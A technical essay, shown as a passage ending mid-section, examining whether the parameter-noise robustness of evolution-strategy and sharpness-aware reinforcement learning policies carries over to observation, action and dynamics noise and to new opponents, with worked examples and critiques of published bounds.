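# Does robustness to parameter perturbation in neural network policies carry over to domain noise and new opponents?

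## The question and the experiment that raised it

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. The agent repeatedly observes its situation, acts and receives some reward until the episode ends. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In most current work, the policy is a neural network that takes in numbers describing the situation and computes an action using its parameters, which are its weights and biases. A network may have a few hundred parameters or many billions. The return is the total reward an agent collects in an episode, and training adjusts the parameters until the return is high. Many algorithms use a discounted return, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, with γ a little below 1.

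Adding a small random number to every weight of a network can barely affect one policy and make another collapse, even if both had the same return beforehand. Such a change is called a parameter perturbation, and parameter robustness is how much of its return a policy keeps under a perturbation of a given size and kind. This matters in practice because engineers routinely prune networks or store their weights at lower precision to save money. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed a fifth of the channels in the feed-forward layers of a language-model agent, and its performance on WebShop, a simulated shopping task, fell nearly to zero.

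The task can also change while the network stays the same, which is called domain noise. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) distinguishes three forms. Observation noise corrupts the policy's inputs. Action noise corrupts its actions, and *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) defines two versions of it. In one, a different action replaces the chosen one with some probability α; in the other, a disturbance is added to the chosen action. A dynamics change alters how the environment responds, as when a robot is slightly heavier or the floor more slippery than in the training simulator.

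In a game, the opponent is also part of the task. Self-play trains a policy against current or past copies of itself. Coevolution evolves two or more populations, each scored against the others. In both cases, a policy meets only the opponents that its own training produced, and a new opponent may play in a way that none of them did.

Does a policy that tolerates noise in its weights also tolerate changes to its task or an unfamiliar opponent? That would be convenient, because anyone with the network and the original task can measure parameter robustness in an afternoon, whereas nobody has a full list of what a policy will meet after training. But there is no obvious reason to expect it. Weight noise changes what the network computes on familiar observations, while a heavier body or a new opponent gives the same network unfamiliar observations.

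The question in this form goes back to *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2018). They showed that evolution strategies (ES) produced policies that were unusually robust to parameter perturbation, and wondered what else that robustness might be good for.

### A cloud and a point

The method is an evolution strategy (ES), in the version that *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) brought to deep reinforcement learning. Each iteration makes many copies of the current parameters θ, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every parameter of every copy, runs each copy in the task, and records its return. It then moves θ in the direction of the noise that went with high returns, weighting each noise vector by the return of its copy. ES does not require a derivative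 of the policy or of the task. For years researchers assumed that ES would not work for very large networks, but *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used it to fine-tune all the parameters of language models with billions of them.

Write f(θ) for the expected return of a policy with parameters θ. Ordinary training looks for the θ that maximises f(θ). ES maximises something else:

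J(θ) = E[ f(θ + σε) ], with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution.

This is the average return of the perturbed copies. *Welcoming the Era of Deep Neuroevolution* (Stanley and Clune, 2017) describes the difference as one between a cloud and a point in the search space.

An example with a single parameter, θ, shows how much this can matter. Suppose the return is zero except on a narrow peak and a wider plateau far from it. The return is 100 within 0.01 of the peak's centre and 80 within 0.1 of the plateau's centre. Ordinary training, if it finds both, settles on the peak. With σ at 0.05, however, a copy centred on the peak stays within 0.01 about 16% of the time, so the average return there is about 16. A copy centred on the plateau stays within 0.1 about 95% of the time, for an average of about 76, so the plateau scores much higher under the ES objective.

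The plateau has the higher average only because σ is large enough. When σ is 0.002, practically every copy stays on the peak, which then averages 100 against the plateau's 80. The two averages are equal when σ is a little under 0.008. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a Taylor expansion to show that, for smooth functions, the average equals f(θ) plus σ²/2 times the trace of the Hessian, plus smaller terms. The trace of the Hessian is the sum of the curvatures along all the parameter axes. It is negative at a maximum, so the second term penalizes sharp curvature, with a penalty proportional to σ².

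Lehman and colleagues ran ES on a handful of two-parameter landscapes to show the same thing, and ES did not do well on all of them. In one landscape, high return lies along a path that narrows as it rises. ES with σ at 0.12 stalled partway because too many of its samples fell off the sides, while plain gradient ascent reached the end. In another, gradient ascent stopped at the first of a row of small peaks, while ES with σ at 0.16 passed over the whole row to the area of highest return. A third landscape is a hill with its summit cut out. The centre of the ES samples settled in the hole, where the return is zero, because the ring around it scored so well. A good average return over a neighbourhood therefore does not guarantee a good policy at its centre.

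Averaging is one way to reward a flat region, a part of parameter space where nearby settings give nearly the same return. Another is to look at the worst nearby setting. This is the idea of sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced for image classifiers. Leaving aside a standard penalty on large weights, SAM looks for the parameters w that minimise

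max L(w + ε), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ,

where L is the training loss and ρ the radius of the neighbourhood. Nobody can search that whole neighbourhood at every step, so SAM approximates. It computes the gradient of the loss, takes a step of length ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, computes the gradient again at that spot, and applies this second gradient to the original parameters. Each update therefore costs two gradient computations instead of one.

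SAM with a radius of 0.05 favours the plateau over the peak, as ES does, because the worst return near the centre is 80 on the plateau and 0 on the peak. But if the plateau had a crack 0.001 wide, 0.03 from the centre, where the return was zero, the ES average would fall by about half a point while the worst case would fall from 80 to 0. "Flat" can thus mean flat on average or flat without exception, and evidence of one is not necessarily evidence of the other. In practice, ES perturbations are also far longer than SAM's.

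### The Humanoid experiment

Two-parameter landscapes are weak evidence about networks with a hundred thousand weights, so Lehman and colleagues turned to Humanoid Locomotion, a standard test in which a simulated human-shaped robot must learn a fast, energy-efficient gait. The policy receives 376 numbers describing the state of the body, and the reward at each step is the sum of four components, as *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes. The task is somewhat random, so the same policy earns different returns in different episodes.

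The experiment compared ES with a genetic algorithm and trust region policy optimization (TRPO). The genetic algorithm mutates a population of networks with Gaussian noise and keeps only the best 5% each generation. It is a natural control because it generates variation in the same way as ES, but its objective does not directly reward robustness. TRPO follows the gradient of the return to make rewarding actions more likely, and limits how far the policy may shift in one update. It never perturbs the weights at random. All three methods trained the same network, with two hidden layers of 256 tanh units and about 167,000 weights.

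To compare policies of similar skill, Lehman and colleagues took them from the point in training where each method reached a return of about 6,000, which they treat as a competent gait. They analysed ten independently trained models per method.

| | ES | Genetic algorithm | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight noise during training (σ) | 0.02 | 0.00224 | none |
| Stage of training | iteration 100 | generation 1,000 | iteration 350 |
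| Training effort | 1,000,000 episodes | 62,505,000 episodes | 21,504,000 simulation steps |
| Rank in robustness at σ = 0.02 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

For each model, they averaged the undisturbed policy's return over 1,000 episodes, then made 1,000 perturbed copies with σ = 0.02 and averaged each copy's return over 100 episodes. The robustness score is the median of the copies' averages divided by the undisturbed policy's average, so a score of 0.5 means that the typical perturbed copy earns half the original's return.

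ES scored significantly higher than both other algorithms (p < 0.01). More surprisingly, TRPO scored significantly higher than the genetic algorithm. Lehman and colleagues also tested the genetic algorithm's policies at the milder noise used in their training, about a ninth as large, and those policies still scored below TRPO's at the full 0.02. Exposure to random mutation during training evidently does not make a policy robust by itself, and how the algorithm uses the mutants also matters. A genetic algorithm that keeps only the few best mutants can stay on a sharp peak as long as some offspring land on it, whereas ES optimizes the average score across all of its mutants.

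Lehman and colleagues also tried training the genetic algorithm with larger mutations, but evolution became unstable because mutants too rarely kept their parents' performance. Policies that survive large perturbations therefore appear to be uncommon in this parameter space.

ES trained under exactly the noise that the test applied, and the other two methods did not, so the experiment is mostly a check that ES achieves its objective in a parameter space far too large to plot. That was worth checking, and Lehman and colleagues claim no more. They say explicitly that TRPO is not deficient for failing a test unrelated to how it searches.

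A second worry is the size of the weights. Noise of 0.02 is large relative to a weight of 0.05 but trivial relative to a weight of 5, so a method could look robust just because it grows large weights. Salimans and colleagues saw this problem, and their version of ES shrinks the weights slightly at every step to keep them from outgrowing the perturbations. But Lehman and colleagues do not report how large the weights of the three kinds of policy were.

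Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, have since repeated the measurement with noise scaled to the size of each layer's weights. They measured the noise level at which half the perturbed copies no longer solve the task. Across thirteen settings built on small control and navigation tasks, the median level for ES was 3.9 times that for PPO, a widely used relative of TRPO. The median for the genetic algorithm was 2.3 times that for PPO, but its advantage varied, and on one of the tasks it did worse than PPO. So weight size does not explain the advantage of ES, at least on these tasks, and the genetic algorithm's low rank in 2018 looks less certain.

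The evidence that ES policies are more robust is weaker for tanh networks, the kind that the Humanoid policies used. Nisioti and colleagues added noise of the same absolute size to every weight, as in the 2018 experiment. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, ES policies changed their actions less than PPO policies did, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 at one noise level and by less at a higher one. On Kinetix, a set of physics puzzles, noise of 0.02 made ES policies fail a level they had solved in 6% of cases and PPO policies in 7%, a negligible difference. PPO's weights there were 26 times smaller, so the same noise was much larger relative to them. *An Atari Model Zoo* (2018), a later paper that shares some authors with the Humanoid study, found that two policy-gradient methods held up best under weight noise on Atari games. The parameter robustness of ES is a tendency with a clear cause,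 but its strength varies between settings.

Wang and colleagues call a policy robust if its perturbed return seldom falls more than some margin ε below the average perturbed return. A policy whose return drops to zero under every perturbation meets this definition, because its return never falls below that average. The 2018 score avoids this problem by dividing by the undisturbed return, but it is still a median, so it does not reflect how badly the worse half of the copies fail.

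### Is ES just finite differences?

A fundamental objection to the 2018 argument is that ES may be just a finite-difference method, in which case it follows the ordinary gradient of the return and has no special tendency to find flat regions. Finite differences is the standard way to estimate a slope without calculus. You change a parameter by a tiny amount, then divide the change in return by the change in the parameter. Doing this one at a time for 167,000 parameters is impractical, so practical versions change all of them at once in random directions. ES looks very similar, and Salimans and colleagues noted that it can be seen as a randomised finite-difference method, especially when σ is small.

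Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, tried to prove that evolution strategies (ES) and finite differences become equivalent in high dimensions. In their setup, both methods draw perturbations from the same Gaussian distribution. For each perturbation, finite differences multiplies the change in return per unit of distance by the perturbation's direction, while ES multiplies the perturbation by the return. Unlike ES, finite differences therefore subtracts the return at the centre of the distribution and divides by the squared length of the perturbation.

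Neither difference matters much. In high dimensions the length of a Gaussian vector is almost constant, close to σ√n for n parameters, with a variance that approaches σ²/2. For the Humanoid network the length is about 8.2, give or take 0.014. Dividing by a constant changes the size of a gradient estimate but not its direction. The subtracted term averages out to zero as the number of samples grows. Raisbeck and colleagues conclude that the distinction between cloud and point becomes less important in large networks, and that the two-dimensional pictures are misleading.

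The algebra in this proof is correct, but ES can be a finite-difference method and still favor flat regions. The finite differences in the proof take steps of length 8.2, while Lehman and colleagues had tiny steps in mind. Raisbeck and colleagues concede that the gradient the two methods share matches the ordinary gradient only if σ is small. They prove that ES resembles finite differences with large steps, a method that also favors flat regions. Zhang and colleagues (the group behind the curvature formula) show this for the standard random two-point estimator. On a test function with many equally good solutions, gradient descent and the estimator with a vanishing step both left the curvature almost unchanged, while the estimator with a step size of 0.1 steadily reduced it.

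The remaining question is whether σ = 0.02 is small. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove that the ES update converges to the ordinary gradient if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of parameters d grows. If σ shrinks at exactly that rate, higher-order terms remain, and if it shrinks more slowly, the update can diverge. For 167,000 parameters, 1/√d is about 0.0024, and the Humanoid runs used about eight times that. The theorem applies in the limit of large d and gives no constants, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

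A companion study shows that 1/√d is only a rough yardstick. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a classifier of handwritten digits with ES at σ = 0.002. The ES gradient had a correlation of only 3.9% with the true one, yet the network reached 96.99% accuracy against 98.69% for gradient descent, and gradient descent with added noise predicted the performance of ES well. Both sides cite this result. The network had 3.3 million parameters, so even σ = 0.002 was more than three times 1/√d. ES can evidently exceed that value and still learn much as a noisy gradient method would.

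The Humanoid result is better evidence, because it comes from measuring the landscape directly. Noise of 0.02 did significantly more damage to TRPO's policies than to ES's, which is hard to explain if both methods followed the same gradient to similar solutions. Raisbeck and colleagues, who ran no experiments, thought ES was unlikely to work at all with a σ too large to approximate the ordinary gradient, but it apparently did on Humanoid.

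The comparison is confounded, however, because TRPO also differs from ES in its discounting, its limit on each update and the amount of data it used, any of which might affect the parameters it reaches. A better test would be to train ES on Humanoid at several values of σ, with everything else fixed, and measure whether parameter robustness rises with σ. Lehman and colleagues varied σ only in the two-parameter landscapes. On balance, the objection is a reason to change the 2018 paper's wording but not to reject its main claim, that ES with a large enough σ moves toward regions where perturbed parameters still work.

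### The two open questions

Lehman and colleagues measured only robustness to parameter perturbation. The perturbed walkers faced the same task as their parents had in training, with Humanoid's usual randomness. The experiment added no noise to the observations, did not interfere with the walkers' actions, and did not change the body or the floor.

In their discussion, they then ask whether such robustness might be desirable for other reasons. They write that policies in robust regions of the search space may also be robust to other kinds of noise, "such as domain noise". They call this interesting to speculate on and leave it for future investigation. They don't propose a mechanism or predict which kind of domain noise it would most likely apply to.

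In passing, they mention one link between the two sorts of noise that complicates the question. Because Humanoid is a noisy task, ES needs a fairly large σ there, or the randomness of the episodes would hide the effect of the perturbations. A noisy task therefore encourages whoever tunes the algorithm to use larger weight noise, which pushes the search towards flat regions. If the resulting policies cope well with noise in the task, the reason might be the flat region or simply the training in a noisy task, and a correlation between the two kinds of robustness would not be enough to tell these explanations apart.

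They are even more cautious about new opponents. They suggest that parameter robustness may also correlate with robustness to new opponents in coevolution or self-play, but add that this "again cannot yet be answered." The Humanoid task has no opponents, so the experiment provides no evidence either way.

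## What theory says about weight noise and task noise

The first layer of a network multiplies the observation by the weights, so an error in one can have the same effect as an error in the other. This makes the first layer the easiest place to look for a link between robustness to weight noise and robustness to task noise. However, only some sensor errors are exactly equivalent to parameter perturbations.

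### An observation error is a bias shift

The first layer computes Wx + b, where x is the observation, W contains the weights and b the biases. The result, called the pre-activation, then goes through a nonlinear function such as tanh. If the sensors add an error δ, the layer computes

W(x + δ) + b = Wx + (b + Wδ).

The rest of the network receives exactly the numbers it would have received from perfect sensors and biases shifted by Wδ.

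A single unit with weights W = (2, 0, 1) and no bias has a pre-activation of 4 at the observation x = (1, 2, 2). If the first sensor reads 0.3 too high, so that δ = (0.3, 0, 0), the pre-activation rises to 4.6. Adding a bias of 0.6 has the same effect, as does changing the weights. The smallest weight change that works is 0.6·x/‖x‖², or about (0.07, 0.13, 0.13), which has length 0.2. The bias shift matches the sensor error at every observation, but this weight change generally matches it only at the original one. At x = (2, 1, 0), for example, the weight change adds 0.27, whereas the sensor error still adds 0.6.

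A constant sensor offset is therefore one fixed bias shift that lasts the whole episode. Lehman and colleagues tested this kind of perturbation when they perturbed each policy once and then ran complete episodes. A policy that keeps its return under every bias shift of length up to r also keeps it under every constant offset δ for which Wδ has length at most r. A sensor with the wrong scale likewise acts as a fixed change to the weights. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) uses the identity W(x + Ax) = (W + WA)x, in which a matrix A distorts the input. If the third sensor always reads 10% high, the unit behaves as though its third weight were 1.1 instead of 1.

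Fresh noise, where the sensor error changes at every step, is different because the network acts with parameters θ + ε₁ at the first step, θ + ε₂ at the second, and so on. Flatness compares whole episodes, each run with a single ε, and implies nothing about episodes in which ε changes. Suppose a robot walking towards a post passes it on the left with a small positive bias shift and on the right with a small negative one. Both versions earn the full return, so the region is flat. But noise that keeps changing sign can make the robot waver and walk into the post.

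A constant error can also do more harm than noise that is redrawn at every step. A constant steering error of 0.1 adds up to 10 over a hundred steps, while independent errors of the same typical size mostly cancel and add up to about 1. So tolerance to either kind of noise does not guarantee tolerance to the other.

Random weight noise can also be roughly converted into an equivalent amount of random sensor noise. Weight noise of standard deviation σ typically moves a unit's pre-activation by σ‖x‖, and sensor noise of standard deviation s moves it by s‖w‖, where w is that unit's weight vector. The two effects are equal when s = σ‖x‖/‖w‖. For the unit above, weight noise of 0.02 has about the same effect as sensor noise of 0.027. With larger weights or smaller observations, the same weight noise corresponds to less sensor noise.

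### How much input sensitivity flatness can rule out

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, turn the first-layer algebra into a general bound. Let f be a network's output and u its derivative with respect to the pre-activation. The gradient of f with respect to the input is then Wᵀu, and its gradient with respect to the first-layer weights is uxᵀ. Comparing their lengths gives

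‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇_W f‖.

If the output hardly depends on the exact first-layer weights, it hardly depends on the exact input either, as long as the weights are not too large and the input is not too small.

Ma and Ying connect this to flatness by considering a network that fits its training data perfectly under squared error. For such a network, the trace of the Hessian equals the average squared gradient of the output with respect to all the parameters. The average squared gradient with respect to the input is therefore at most ‖W‖²/min‖x‖² times the trace. They also trained image classifiers with various learning rates and batch sizes, and found that the input and parameter gradients were strongly correlated.

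The inequality also holds for a policy's actions, but the step to flatness is harder to extend to returns, because a return is not a squared error that training can bring to zero. The return can be flat even if the actions change a lot with the weights, because many different actions lead to the same reward.

Another problem is that the bound is an average over inputs. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) try to derive a robustness guarantee for each input from flatness. They rewrite a small change in the input as a change in the features that reach the last layer, and then, using Petzka and colleagues' identity, as a change in that layer's weights. They conclude that flatness gives robustness near an input but not further away. Adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) often lie in large flat regions where the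 network is confidently wrong, because the curvature for an input shrinks as the network's confidence approaches 100%, whether or not its answer is correct.

Opazo (2026) points out in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* that even the local guarantee has a gap. At a minimum of the average loss, the average gradient is zero, but the gradients for single examples need not be. His counterexample has three training examples with the same input, x = 1, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The best fit gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, where the three gradients cancel. Moving the input to 0.99 then raises the loss on an example labelled 1 by 0.0023, more than 210 times the bound from Walter and colleagues' formula. Opazo repairs the bound for errors in the features by keeping the gradient term for each example.

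The same problem can affect policies, because a return averages over many situations. A bias shift that makes a walker lean left may help when it is drifting right and hurt when it is drifting left, and if these effects cancel, the return looks flat. But a sensor error that pushes the walker left only when it is already drifting left would hurt every time.

### Random noise and the worst case

The ES noise in the Humanoid experiment has a length of about 8.2 and points in a random direction. In *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Yoon (2025) trained their main policies using SAM, which perturbs the parameters in approximately the worst direction, with a radius of 0.008 or 0.01. The ES perturbation is more than 800 times as long.

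The length is misleading, however. A random vector in 167,000 dimensions spreads its length so thinly that it typically moves only 0.02 along any given direction. Near a smooth maximum, the average loss of return under random noise is about σ²/2 times the sum of all the curvatures (counted as positive numbers here), while the worst-case loss within radius ρ is about ρ²/2 times the largest curvature. Two invented landscapes show what this means for σ = 0.02 and ρ = 0.01:

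| Landscape | Average loss under ES noise | Worst loss within SAM's radius |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature 1 in all 167,000 directions | 33 | 0.00005 |
| Curvature 10,000 in one direction, 0 in the rest | 2 | 0.5 |

A policy in the first landscape easily tolerates SAM's perturbation but does badly under ES noise, because tiny losses in 167,000 directions add up.

The reverse is less clear-cut. In any quadratic landscape of this kind, a policy that tolerates ES noise also tolerates SAM's perturbation at these sizes. The sum of the curvatures is at least as large as the largest one, and 0.02 is twice 0.01, so the average loss under ES noise is at least four times SAM's worst-case loss. But real returns are not quadratic, and a narrow crack like the one in the earlier plateau example ruins only the worst case. This result also no longer holds if the adversary may use the full length of 8.2. In the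 second landscape, a perturbation of that length along the one sharp direction would cause 167,000 times as much loss as random noise does.

*How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) proves that penalising worst-direction sharpness during training lowers the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the largest curvature), whereas penalising average sharpness lowers the trace. SAM itself lowers the largest eigenvalue when each update uses all the data, and the trace when each update uses a single example. Practical training lies between these cases. SAM also estimates the worst direction from one gradient, and the estimate can be poor. In experiments with a six-layer image classifier, *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) found that SAM's step was often badly aligned with the sharpest direction, and that SAM did not efficiently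 reduce the largest eigenvalue. A policy trained with SAM is therefore not necessarily flat in the worst direction.

Random and adversarial errors also differ for sensor noise. If the return falls fastest along one direction in Humanoid's 376-dimensional input space, a random error typically has only about a nineteenth (1/√376) of its length along that direction. Good results with random weight noise are therefore weak evidence of robustness to an adversary who chooses the sensor errors.

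### From flat reward to robust actions

Lee and Yoon offer the most direct theorem on the 2018 question, although it concerns errors in actions and not in observations. They use two definitions:

- A maximum θ* is **E-flat** if the expected return stays at its value r* under every parameter perturbation of length up to E, and falls under some longer one.
- A policy is **Δ-action robust** if the expected return stays at r* when errors δₜ of length up to Δ disturb its actions, and falls for some larger errors.

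Their Proposition 1 is that an E-flat maximum gives a Δ*-action robust policy, where

Δ* ≤ ‖J‖E + O(E²).

J is the Jacobian of the policy's mean action, a matrix of how fast each component of the action changes with each parameter.

The proof takes a policy that draws its actions in state s from a Gaussian with mean μ(s) and a fixed spread. A parameter perturbation ε moves the mean by δₜ, which is about Jε and has length at most ‖J‖E plus a smaller term. Moving the mean by δₜ is the same as adding δₜ to every action drawn, so the perturbed policy earns exactly what the original policy would earn with those errors in its actions. The perturbed policy earns r* by flatness, so the original policy still earns r* when its actions contain these errors.

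The argument is sound up to this point, but it does not support Lee and Yoon's conclusion that the return stays at r* for all errors of length up to Δ*. Their definition allows any sequence of errors, and they have covered only those that a single parameter shift can produce.

A small example shows that the difference matters. An agent chooses a number twice. It earns 100 minus 100 times the gap between the two numbers, or nothing if either number is outside the range from −1 to 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and outputs θ both times, with negligible random spread. Every θ from −1 to 1 earns 100, so θ = 0 is flat with E = 1. The Jacobian is 1, so according to the proof the policy should tolerate any action errors up to 1. Yet errors of +0.1 and then −0.1 reduce the return to 80. Smaller errors of opposite sign also reduce it, so the policy is not Δ-action robust for any positive Δ.

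Large networks are less rigid than this one. A network can have more parameters than an episode has actions, so some parameter shift may reproduce a given sequence of errors. But if the errors differ sharply between two nearly identical states, that shift may have to be very large, because the network gives nearly the same output in both. Independent noise at every step produces many such differences.

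A guarantee also needs a lower bound on Δ*, but the inequality gives only an upper bound, which could hold even if Δ* were one millionth. ‖J‖ measures how far a parameter shift can move the action in the easiest direction, while a guarantee depends on the hardest one. Suppose parameter shifts of length up to 0.01 can move one motor by 0.1 and another by only 0.01. The formula gives 0.1, but flatness does not cover an error of 0.05 in the second motor. A lower bound would use the smallest singular value of J, which measures movement in the hardest direction.

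Part of the result still holds, without approximation, if the network's last layer is linear, has a bias for each action component, and sends its output straight to the motors. Shifting those biases by δ then adds δ to the action in every state, so an E-flat policy keeps its full return under any constant action error of length up to E. With E equal to SAM's radius, this guarantee covers only constant errors of up to about 0.01, while Lee and Yoon's experiments apply fresh action noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.5. Proposition 1 therefore does not explain whatever robustness those experiments show.

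They worry that the norm of the Jacobian, ‖J‖, may be very large in deep networks, and argue that weight decay, gradient clipping and SAM itself help keep it under control. But in their formula a smaller Jacobian gives a smaller tolerance. The return can be flat because the reward hardly changes when the action does, or because the action hardly changes when the parameters do. Only the first protects against errors in the action. A policy whose output unit is saturated at full throttle may tolerate weight noise and still crash when something disturbs the throttle.

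Lee and Yoon also remark that a flat maximum solves the max-min problem of action-robust reinforcement learning, which is to find the policy with the best worst-case return. Even if the proposition holds, this is true only if no other policy has a worst-case return above r*. For example, a flat local maximum with a return of 50 is a poor solution if another policy's return never falls below 70.

### Changes to the dynamics and the reward

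For other kinds of change, Lee and Yoon give only what they call an informal link. A change in the dynamics sends the agent to different states after the same action, which changes the rewards it collects. They reason, by analogy with supervised learning, that a policy at a flat maximum should cope with changed rewards and so with changed dynamics. The main difficulty, which they don't address, is that flatness describes returns under the old dynamics.

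Some dynamics changes do reduce to parameter perturbations, however, by algebra similar to that for the first layer. A motor that delivers 17% less force than commanded has the same effect as multiplying the weights and biases of a linear output layer by 0.83. If a motor pushes a single mass, making that mass 20% heavier changes its acceleration exactly as much as making the motor 17% weaker. The added mass is then equivalent to a fixed parameter perturbation, and flatness covers that perturbation if it is small enough. If the output layer's parameters have a total length of 1, the perturbation has a length of 0.17, which is 17 times SAM's larger radius.

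| Change in the task | Equivalent parameter change | One fixed perturbation per episode? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant sensor offset | Shift of the first-layer biases | Yes |
| Sensor with the wrong scale | Change in the first-layer weights | Yes |
| Fresh sensor noise | New first-layer bias shift at every step | No |
| Constant action error | Shift of the output biases | Yes |
| Weaker motor | Smaller output weights and biases | Yes |
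| Fresh action noise | New output bias shift at every step | No |
| Slippery floor | None in general | No |

A slippery floor is harder because a foot can slide in ways that no motor command would produce. A new opponent poses the same difficulty because it is part of the dynamics the policy faces.

Flatness gives a trained policy no special protection against changes in the reward. If the new reward differs from the old by at most η at every step, the discounted return of any policy, flat or sharp, changes by at most η/(1 − γ), which is 100η when γ is 0.99. Flatness could help during training, since errors in the reward may shift the apparent maximum a little, and a small shift lowers the return less in a flat region.

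### Replacing exact flatness with a tolerance

Lee and Yoon's definition of flatness requires the return to be constant over a ball of parameters, which is unrealistic for a trained network. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead let the return fall by up to L̂ within the ball. They derive a matching form of action robustness, in which an action error of length up to D* lowers the return by at most L̂.

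They study language model training, where the prompt is the state and the complete reply is a single action. Each episode has only one action, so the two-step counterexample does not apply. They also assume that J has full row rank, which means that for every direction, some parameter shift moves the action that way. This excludes a motor that no parameter affects. But they keep the same upper bound, D* ≤ ‖J‖E + O(E²).

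The direction of that inequality matters in their next step, where they bound the slope of the reward with respect to the action. If an action error of length D costs at most L̂, and the slope changes at a rate of at most β, then the slope at the centre is at most

L̂/D + βD/2.

With L̂ = 1 and β = 10, the bound is 10.5 for D = 0.1 and about 100 for D = 0.01. The bound grows without limit as D shrinks, so knowing only that D is at most 0.1 gives no finite bound. Using the smallest singular value of J would solve this problem for a single prompt. With many prompts, the averaging problem returns, because gains on some prompts can offset losses on others.

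Ackermann and colleagues use the slope bound to argue that reward models are more accurate at flat maxima, and they test this claim on language models. They acknowledge that their theory assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. They also do not show that training for flatness avoids regions where the reward is flat but wrong.

### Same behaviour, different sharpness

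Sharpness need not mean that a policy is fragile to anything in its task. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) prove this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* for networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, so you can multiply one layer's weights by α, divide the next layer's by α, and get a network that computes exactly the same function.

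The smallest example is f(x) = w₂·ReLU(w₁x), with both weights equal to 1. Changing the weights to w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1 leaves the output the same for every x, so the network responds to sensor noise exactly as before. But at x = 1, adding 0.1 to w₂ now raises the output from 1 to 2, instead of from 1 to 1.1. The squared gradient of the output with respect to the weights, which gives the trace of the Hessian in Ma and Ying's setting, grows from 2 to about 100.

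Dinh and colleagues show that rescaling a network's weights can make the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at a minimum arbitrarily large. If flatness is defined as the volume of the connected region in which the loss stays nearly constant, every minimum is infinitely flat. Raw sharpness therefore cannot determine how a policy responds to domain noise, because two policies that behave identically can differ in sharpness by any amount.

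This does not refute the claim that flat policies are robust. In the example, no rescaling brings the squared gradient below 2, so rescaling alone cannot make a network that is sensitive to its input look flat. Ma and Ying make the same distinction, that flatness is not necessary for good behaviour on new data but may be sufficient.

The usual remedy is to adjust sharpness for the size of the weights. In the example, w₁² times the squared gradient with respect to w₁ is 1·1 = 1 before the rescaling and 100·0.01 = 1 after it. Petzka and colleagues' relative flatness uses this idea. In the simplified form that Walter and colleagues use, relative flatness is the squared norm of a layer's weights times the trace of that layer's Hessian. Nisioti and colleagues make a similar adjustment in experiments by scaling weight noise to the size of each layer's weights.

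Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, goes further by treating all the rescaled versions of a network as a single point and measuring curvature in the resulting space. For networks that fit their training data perfectly, he proves that flatness in this space still bounds the average sensitivity to the input, so the first-layer link is not just an artefact of how the weights are scaled. But the bound still includes the size of the first layer's weights, and it depends on additional assumptions about how the rescaled versions relate to one another.

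Some ambiguity remains after adjusting for size. Classifiers and policies with discrete actions often end in a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. Adding the same vector to every row of the last layer's weights shifts all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but Opazo shows that it can make the simplified measure arbitrarily large. Subtracting the average row before measuring solves this problem.

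The Humanoid policies and Lee and Yoon's policies used tanh units, so rescaling does not preserve the network's function exactly. But tanh is almost linear for small inputs, so a layer whose inputs stay in that range can be rescaled moderately with little effect on the network's output.

### Two policies that break the link

Neither kind of robustness implies the other, and a single linear unit is enough to show it. Let the action be w·x + b.

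A policy can tolerate observation noise but not weight noise. For example, suppose a task gives a reward of 100 if the action is within 0.01 of 0.5 and nothing otherwise. Observation noise cannot affect a policy with w = 0 and b = 0.5, because its action doesn't depend on its sensors. But at x = (1, 2, 2), adding noise of standard deviation 0.02 to all the parameters typically moves the action by 0.06, and only about one perturbed copy in eight still gets the reward. A less extreme example is a ReLU policy that tolerates sensor noise and has two of its layers rescaled by a factor of 1,000 in opposite directions. It behaves exactly as before, but a little weight noise now ruins its performance.

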